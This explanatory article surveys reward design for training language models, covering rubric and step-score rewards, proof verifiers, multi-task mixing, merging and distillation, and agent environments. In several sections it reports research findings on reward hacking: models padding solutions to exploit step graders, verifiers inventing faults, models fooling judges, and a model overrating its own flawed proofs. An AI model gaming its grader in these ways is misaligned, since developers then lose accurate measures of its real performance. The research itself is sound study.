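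Developers can add criteria with negative weights. In Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, a reply that avoids the fault earns points equal to the size of the negative weight. With a weight of −5 for false statements, Summary A would score (7 + 5) / 15 = 0.8 and Summary B 10 / 15 = 0.67, which correctly ranks A above B. But someone has to think of the fault in advance, and the judge has to detect it. HealthBench's rubrics give about three quarters of their weight to inclusion, so some of the gain that Gunjal and colleagues found may have come from longer, more complete replies that aren't better overall.

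### Scoring the steps

Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. had people label individual steps, but later developers often used software to estimate the labels. The software cuts off a solution after a step, has a model finish it several times and records the share of completions that reach the correct answer. Suppose a solution for the sum of the primes below 20 has listed 2, 3, 5, 7 and, wrongly, 9. If one of eight completions still reaches the correct answer, 77, the step scores 0.125. If the solution had listed 11 instead of 9, the score might be 0.875.

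Such an estimate measures the model's chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is true. A false step will get a high score if the model usually notices and corrects it, and a sound step may get a low score if it leads towards a difficult solution that the model can't finish.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a step grader with automatic labels and added its scores to the correctness reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model became less accurate than one trained on correctness alone. Because every harmless step added to the reward, the model learned to write more and more of them, until some were a single word or an emoji. The step scores for one solution added up to 146.42.

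Capping each step's reward at zero removes the incentive for padding, because extra steps can then lower the total reward but never raise it. A step with score r receives min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 receives 0 and one that scores 0.20 receives −0.70. In later runs by Gao and colleagues, this change stabilised training, as did a version that used the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps.

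Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, solve a different problem, which is how to combine correctness and step scores. Their method ranks the answers to each question by correctness first, and uses the step grader only to order answers with the same result. The answer in position ρ out of G then has the advantage

A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1) / (G − 1).

They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same math problems and averaged the results of seven math tests.

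| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 37.4% |
| Step scores alone | 36.4% |
| Correctness and step scores, equal weights | 37.5% |
| Correctness and step scores, weighted 80 to 20 | 39.5% |
| Correctness first, then step scores | 42.1% |

Adding step scores to correctness gained almost nothing, while ranking by correctness first gained nearly five points. However, each math figure comes from a single training run.

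The ranking can also make wrong answers more likely. If two of eight answers are correct, their advantages are +2.00 and +1.43, but the two wrong answers with the highest step grades also get positive advantages, of +0.86 and +0.29. Training reinforces these less strongly than the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, the step grades alone determine which ones are reinforced.

Pronesti and colleagues tested whether the model would exploit the step grader if they trained it three times as long. With the two rewards added together, the average step score rose from 0.65 to 0.91, the answers became 2.4 times as long and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. With correctness first, the model still exploited the step grader but lost less accuracy. The step score rose from 0.64 to 0.77, the answers nearly doubled in length and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%.

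The method also beat correctness alone on medical exams (65.2% against 62.7%) and on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials (59.5% against 57.7%). But Pronesti and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics, medicine and risk of bias. Their 2026 results therefore support step scores as a way to improve performance in the trained subject, including outside mathematics, but don't show that training in one subject helps in another. The closest result to transfer was within medicine, where training on multiple-choice questions also improved open-ended replies, according to one language-model judge.

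### Grading a whole proof

A proof has no final number to match, because the steps are the answer. A grade for a complete proof therefore arrives at the end, like an outcome reward, but depends on the quality of every step. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a training method around such grades:

1. Mathematicians graded proofs written by a model. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with small gaps 0.5, and one with a fatal error 0.
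2. The researchers trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then grade it. If the experts gave grade s and the verifier gave s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.
3. They trained a second grader to check whether the faults on the verifier's list were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this grader's score.
4. They used the verifier's grades to train a model that writes proofs.

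Without the second grader, the verifier could receive full reward for giving a bad proof the right grade, even if it justified that grade with invented faults. Adding the second grader raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader also measured that improvement, so part of it could come from the verifier learning to write what this grader scores highly.

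The proof-writing model also had to grade its own work. Its reward weighted the verifier's grade for the proof at 0.76 and an accurate, well-supported self-assessment at 0.24. If the proof is worthless, a model that correctly explains why gets 0.24, while one that rates it perfect gets nothing. An ordinary correctness reward would give both zero. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find faults.

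The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked its proofs. The model reached these scores with a large search that began with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on final answers alone, so the scores can't show how much the new reward contributed. They also tested the model only on mathematical proofs, which leaves open whether learning to find faults in a proof helps a model find them in a legal argument or a medical diagnosis.

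### Teaching reasons

Training examples may matter as much as how a grader scores them. *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026 by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, compares several kinds of training material on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour.

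Other training material generalised further. One model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which it had to make the decision itself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

This experiment compares training data, so it can't show whether rewarding outcomes would have generalised less well than training on the advice or the documents. Testing that would require changing the reward while keeping the examples the same. The experiment does show that a model can do well on a test because of training whose effects barely generalise beyond that test.

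Documents about principles don't always work either, as the experiment with synthetic documents in *Shallow Beliefs* showed. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was a general judgement in a statement of the team's priorities, not a new measurement, and it is compatible with the successes Kutasov and colleagues found.

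### Does the limit disappear or move into the judge?

Language-model verifiers let a model in training earn a reward for a correct answer in its own words, but the model can also fool them. How much this matters depends partly on the model being trained. Huang and colleagues found that one small verifier was easy to fool in tests, but their math model never exploited it in training. They suspect that the math model wasn't capable enough. If so, a verifier that is safe to use today could fail with a stronger model. Making the verifier larger helps only to a degree. One 72-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics was fooled by 12.0% of the researchers' tricks on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

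*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) replaces the separate judge with a reward based on the probability that the model being trained gives to the reference answer. It reports results as good as those with a verifier or better. Every question still needs a reference answer, and a model that would naturally write 4.9 N·m gets less credit when the reference is 4.9 J.

Rubric-based rewards are limited by both the judge and the list of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The judge had accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited something the reply only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore helps, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric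 leaves out.

Ranking by correctness limits the damage from a bad step grader, but it makes the method depend completely on the correctness check. A right answer that the check rejects ranks below every answer it accepts, however good the reasoning. Mathematicians' grades were the original standard for proofs, but automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert opinion in quality checks. Experts will need to repeat these quality checks as the proofs get harder, and each round will take them longer.

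Training on reasons and principles can remove the need for a judge to score every answer. Developers still have to check whether the model's behaviour has changed. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on cases similar to those in a test, and it would have looked like a success if they had run only that test.

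## Training on many kinds of task

Better grading has mostly helped on the tasks it was designed for, so developers who want a broadly capable model also train it on many kinds of task. They can mix the tasks in one run, train on them one after another, or train a separate specialist model for each and then combine them. These choices affect individual skills more than average performance. Researchers still disagree about whether training on enough tasks would prepare a model for work it wasn't trained on, partly because many real jobs can't be repeated and checked thousands of times.

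### Three ways to combine subjects

In a mixed run, the questions come from several subjects, each answer goes to the grader for its subject, and one model learns from all the scores. The developer has to choose how much of each subject to include. Mixing can also reduce the model's skill in a subject, as it did for conversation when Yin and colleagues mixed chat with math.

Sequential, or cascade, training covers one subject fully before moving to the next. Each stage can have its own settings, such as a limit on answer length, but a later stage may undo what the model learned in an earlier one.

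The third approach starts with separate copies of one model, each trained on a different subject. The developer can merge the copies by combining their weights (parameters), or distil them by training a single student model to behave like all of them. Developers often combine approaches, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super.

### Later stages erode earlier gains

In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on math, open-ended chat and instructions with checkable constraints, using 8,000 prompts for each. Programs scored the responses to the math and instruction prompts, and a language model scored the chat responses. The table shows average test scores for each kind of task.

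| Training | Math | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Math only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instructions only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| Instructions, then chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| Instructions, then chat, then math | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| Instructions, then math, then chat | 60.3 | 44.9 | 35.3 |
| All three mixed | 60.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 |

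Training on math alone raised the math score by 8.2 points, while the chat and instruction-following scores each fell by about a point. Those two drops could be due to chance, because Zhang and colleagues ran each training setup once, and the average chat score of the other model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, had a standard deviation of more than a point.

Some stages of the sequence lowered scores on other tasks. The chat stage cut the math score from 52.7 to 48.1, well below where the model had started. The math stage more than reversed that drop, but the chat score then lost 1.3 of the 6.6 points it had gained. By the end, instruction following had lost about a fifth of its gain. Math and chat scores were each higher when that task was trained last rather than in the middle. Despite these losses, both orders averaged 48.3 over all eight tests, slightly more than the 47.8 for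 mixing the tasks.

To reduce the erosion, CARE-RL compares each later update with the directions in which earlier stages moved the weights. It enlarges the part of the update that points in those directions by 20%, shrinks the part that points the opposite way to a fifth of its size, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if earlier training moved the weights east and the update for a new subject would move them 3 units north and 1 unit west, CARE-RL moves them 3 units north and 0.2 units west.

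Zhang and colleagues also replaced the chat grader with one that chooses its criteria for each prompt. Together the two changes raised the average from 48.3 to 50.7, and either change alone gave about half of that gain. A stricter version that blocked all movement along the old directions protected earlier skills best, but its average was only 48.7. Some of what the model learns from a new subject apparently lies along directions it has already used.

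### Merging specialists

In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared mixing, merging and distilling on the same data. They trained five specialists from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The specialists covered math, science, code, instruction following and agent tasks, in which the model uses workplace software tools.

Merging needs no further training. If θ₀ stands for the starting model's weights and τᵢ for the changes that training made in specialist i, the merged model is

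θ₀ + 0.6 (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ₅).

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the starting model and 0.54, 0.53, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.50 in the five specialists. The changes add up to 0.06, and 0.6 times that is 0.036, so the merged weight is 0.536. The weight fell in the fourth specialist, but the increases in the first three were larger in total.

### Distilling several teachers into one student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD, trains the student on its own answers, with the specialists as teachers:

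1. The software picks a prompt from a mixture of all the subjects.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. The specialist in that subject reads the answer and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the student's token there.
4. The software subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's. A positive result means that the student favours the token more than the teacher does, so training makes it less likely. A negative result makes it more likely.
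5. The updated student answers new prompts, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student is listing the primes below 20 and writes 2, 3, 5, 7, 9. The student and teacher both give each of the first four numbers a probability of about 99%, so the difference in log probability is close to zero. If the student gave the 9 a probability of 30% and the teacher gave it 1%, the difference is ln(0.30/0.01), or 3.4. Training then strongly reduces the probability of the 9 and barely affects the other numbers. Under GRPO, by contrast, every token in the answer would share one advantage.

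The average of this difference over the student's possible tokens is the KL divergence from student to teacher. No verifier scores the student's answers, so the outcome rewards affect the student only through what the specialists learned from them. The objective does not reward the student for doing better than its teachers.

### Close averages, different skills

Each cell in the table gives the result for the 4-billion-parameter model, then the 8-billion-parameter one. The scores are percentages, and the row for the specialists shows each specialist's score only on its own subject. The GPU-hours include those used to train the specialists where a method needs them.

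| Model | All eight tests | AIME 2026 | Instructions (IFBench) | Agent tasks (BFCL) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 / 42.0 | 53.1 / 14.6 | 30.3 / 25.9 | 63.9 / 58.6 | none |
| Five specialists | 63.9 / 53.8 | 58.4 / 39.9 | 49.0 / 42.8 | 72.2 / 64.9 | 5,220 / 4,670 |
| Merged | 63.7 / 53.7 | 61.6 / 43.3 | 41.0 / 37.0 | 71.8 / 63.5 | 5,220 / 4,670 |
| Mixed run | 62.3 / 54.6 | 59.0 / 47.2 | 39.8 / 37.9 | 71.3 / 65.6 | 3,042 / 3,138 |
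| Distilled | 63.3 / 53.2 | 57.5 / 41.0 | 47.3 / 42.8 | 72.4 / 62.2 | 5,960 / 5,569 |

The three methods' average scores differ by at most 1.4 points, but their scores on single tests differ by up to 8.6. Merging and mixing beat the math specialist on AIME but fell well short of the instruction specialist on IFBench. Distillation stayed close to its teachers on both. It also learned fastest, making at least 70% of its gain in the first third of training, but it requires the most training in total because it needs five fully trained teachers.

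The specialists' results on one another's tests help explain the pattern. Training on math or science improved scores in both subjects. Math training raised scores on graduate-level science questions by about 5 points, nearly as much as science training did. This probably explains why the 8-billion-parameter mixed run beat the math specialist on AIME despite seeing fewer math prompts (25,800 versus 38,400). Instruction following got no such benefit from the other tasks, so its progress in the mixed run depended on its own prompts, which made up 19% of the total.

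Instruction training also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on agent tasks by 9.8 points, and the drop grew as training went on. The mixed run included the same two subjects but still scored 71.3% on agent tasks, far above the starting model. A 12% share of agent prompts was apparently enough to prevent the damage, so leaving a skill out of training seems a bigger risk than training it alongside skills that conflict with it.

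Wu and colleagues looked for the same relationships in the weights by measuring the angles between the specialists' weight changes. The changes for math and science were slightly aligned, while those for instruction following and agent tasks were almost unrelated to everything else. If no other specialist changes the weights in the same direction, the merged model moves only 0.6 of the way along a specialist's change. This fits the result for instruction following, where the merged model kept 57% and 66% of the specialist's gain on IFBench. But it kept 95% and 78% of the gain on agent tasks, whose changes were just as unrelated to the others. The 9.8-point loss also shows that two subjects can affect each other even when the angle between their changes is close to 90 degrees.

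None of the three methods widened the range of math problems the 4-billion-parameter model could solve. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the combined models were indistinguishable from the starting model. They also scored no lower than the starting model on factual recall and reasoning over long documents, which were not part of the training.

### Measuring whether two subjects pull the same way

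A developer who mixes subjects would like to know during training which ones help the others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, estimate this from the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the direction in which a training step changes the weights. For two gradients u and v, the cosine is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. A small step on one subject should reduce the training loss on another roughly in proportion to u · v, so a positive cosine predicts help and a negative one predicts harm.

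Real gradients are too long to compare at every step, so the method uses only the gradient for the model's last four layers. It compresses this gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves angles, then scales the result to a length of one and keeps a running average for each subject. Every two steps, it computes the cosine between each pair of running averages. A subject's transfer score depends on how its average cosine with the other subjects compares with theirs.

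The software then draws more questions from subjects with high transfer scores. It also gives some weight to how much the model is currently learning from each subject, which it measures by the average size of the advantages.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the six GURU subjects, using 1,000 questions in each and taking the science questions from a different source. The method raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model to 33.9%, compared with 31.8% when the software chose subjects at random. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31.3% with the method and 29.2% with random choice. A version that considered only current learning scored 32.1% with Qwen and 28.5% with Llama. That version settled on science, where the model was learning quickly early on, even though science questions helped the other subjects less than questions about tables did.

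Tables had positive cosines with simulation, science and logic. Math and code had negative cosines with almost every other subject, and the most negative with each other. Yang and colleagues attribute this to pre-training. They argue that models like Qwen3 have already seen so much math and code that more training on either improves existing skills specific to that subject instead of building reasoning that other subjects share.

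They did not test that explanation, which would require models with different amounts of math and code in their pre-training. The Qwen model's improvement on the coding test HumanEval, from 27.7% to 66.7% during training, also counts against the explanation. Some of that gain may only reflect better-formatted answers, but the model still seems to have had room to improve at coding.

The result also seems to contradict the weight changes that Wu and colleagues measured, in which math and code were slightly aligned. However, the curriculum experiment compared the directions of individual training steps in the last layers of a small base model, while Wu and colleagues compared the total weight changes of fully trained specialists that started from instruction-following models. Two subjects can push the weights in opposing directions at a given step and still change the model in similar directions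 overall. The cosines were also all small, mostly between −0.15 and 0.15 in the curriculum experiment and no higher than about 0.05 for the specialists.

Math and code scores finished at or slightly above their level under random sampling, even though the method sampled those subjects less. The gradient is therefore useful for ranking subjects during a run, but it can miss indirect benefits, so a negative cosine is not a good reason to drop a subject.

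### Which environments prepare an agent for others

An agent acts in an environment, such as a website or a game, over many steps and usually gets a single reward at the end. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked which environments are best to train on when it isn't known where the agent will be used. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (pushing a box around a grid) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments).

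The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so the researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on examples from every environment except Sokoban. The table shows success rates from this starting point. Bold figures are for the environment used in training.

| Trained on | Characters per observation | Average steps | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
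| None | | | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Scores fell in every environment other than the one used for training, but they fell least after training on SciWorld or Sokoban. Liu and colleagues point to two features that these environments share. Their observations contain a lot of information (measured in characters), and their tasks need long plans (measured by the average number of steps). Realism mattered less, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved more laboratory skill than training on household chores, even though the chores resemble the laboratory tasks much more closely.

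Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban model for twice as long to test whether it had forgotten less only because it had learned less. By then its Sokoban success had risen by about 68 points, more than the ALFWorld model had gained on ALFWorld. It still retained more of its performance on other tasks than the ALFWorld and WebShop models did.

Four environments are too few to establish two causes, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. The step count is also a doubtful measure of planning, because a failed attempt counted as the maximum of 50 steps. The environments with the highest averages were those in which the starting model failed most often, so difficulty could explain the ranking just as well as planning does.

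The evidence on information richness is better because the researchers varied it directly. They added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to half of the training attempts without changing the tasks. Average success in the other environments rose by 6% to 33% in relative terms across six comparisons, calculated from the reported success rates. With the added text, the model trained on WebShop reached 25.8% on household chores instead of 17.0%, and so ended above its starting point. The extra text may work by teaching the model to ignore distractions, which is a narrower benefit than "richness" suggests.

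The preparatory fine-tuning protected the skills it covered but left others more likely to decline. After training on Sokoban, the model's shopping success fell by 56% without the preparation and by only 11% with it. Sokoban was not part of the preparation, and training on WebShop cut Sokoban scores by 36% in the prepared model while leaving them about level in the unprepared one. Writing out reasoning before each action also helped preserve performance in unfamiliar environments, even though it did not improve results in the training environment.

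Results from vision models are also mixed. In Meng, Du and colleagues' *Gym-V* (2026), models trained on one category of puzzle usually improved on others, and the paper concludes that training on broad categories transfers while training on narrow ones can hurt performance. It ranks "cognition" puzzles as the broadest category, but its measure includes improvement on the category used for training. When that is excluded, cognition drops from first to fifth of six, though geometry, which the paper calls narrow, stays last.

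Transfer between games was weaker. Training on any of three other games raised the score on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake safely, from 0.3 to between 26 and 45. Some of this gain may come from simply learning to make valid moves, because the starting score was so low. Training on FrozenLake slightly lowered the score on the number puzzle 2048.

### Can developers build enough environments?

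Dwarkesh Patel describes the AI companies' bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. If a model practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, it should acquire general habits, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague assignment for weeks. Supporters accept that models need far more practice than people do, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. A model might also keep months of work experience in its context, the text it can consult while it works, and so learn a job without any change to its weights.

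In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis argue that the major recent gains in models' abilities have come from using more computation for reinforcement learning. The supply of tasks is a practical obstacle to such training. According to jxzhangjhu's *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a test for agents typically has a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

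Models could help by building training environments themselves. In an undated post, Redwood Research expected some benefit from this but saw no reason to predict a point at which models would suddenly begin to supply their own training.

Patel's main objection is that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. Programming qualifies because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a project. Buying something on Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand automated shoppers. Developers can build imitation websites instead. This takes a lot of work, but Patel expects models to take it over and thinks ordinary computer use may soon be solved.

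No simulation is available for winning a court case, an election or a market for a new product. The result may take months or years, and nobody can start again and change one decision. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task to compare, and a lawsuit happens only once.

Training on environments would then have to generalise to work that has no environment. Patel doubts that it generalises that far, and cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can get worse on texts longer than those they trained on, but admits he may be reading too much into it. The agent experiments also justify some caution, because training in one environment made the model worse in the others. But they used a small model and one environment at a time, so they don't test what training on thousands of environments would do. The guarantees that Zhu and colleagues calculated don't show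 whether training generalises that far either, because they cover only subjects with a test.

In July 2026 Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*. According to shashikant86, in *RLM Code*, they argue that generalisation can also come from the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, how it divides up work and where it stores results. This may be cheaper than training the model on more kinds of task. Suppose a model has learned to count complaints in a short list of reviews. A harness can split 10,000 reviews into short lists like those used in training, have the model count the complaints in each one and add up the counts.

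*Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026), written for the software company Braintrust, summarises two of the claims, that a model trained on short inputs works on inputs 8 to 32 times longer, and that a strategy carries over to other subjects that divide up in the same way. Hurley tested whether the model would also combine results in a familiar way where that doesn't work, such as adding up counts when the task is to find the longest review. The trained model made this mistake no more often than the untrained one, but one accuracy result changed by about 0.4 when only the random seed changed, so the test could easily have missed an effect. A harness also doesn't remove Patel's objection, because a lawsuit doesn't divide into pieces that a model can practise separately.

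Models have recently solved mathematical problems that had no known answer, so no training question could have supplied it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), for example, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. But a proof alone doesn't show which part of a model's training made it possible. It is evidence for outcome rewards only if the developer describes the training, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2 and NVIDIA did in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*.

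In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that if a human-like learner were really close, the whole approach of training on checkable outcomes would be doomed. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

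Results in mathematics support the first forecast, about AI research, better than the second, about law and politics. A model can attempt a theorem any number of times and a program can check a formal proof. Much AI research similarly consists of experiments that a computer can repeat. Law and politics allow neither repeated attempts nor automatic checking. A possible drawback of more varied training is that it strengthens a model's habit of working out what its grader rewards.

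The June essay proposes that models learn from real work instead. After a week on a job, a model has a record of what it tried and what happened. If the user approves of the result, training would bring the model's predictions without the record closer to those it makes with it. This uses the token-by-token comparison from MOPD, with the model that has the record as the teacher. The method needs no simulator or repeated attempts, but the model must already be able to draw the right lessons from its experience.
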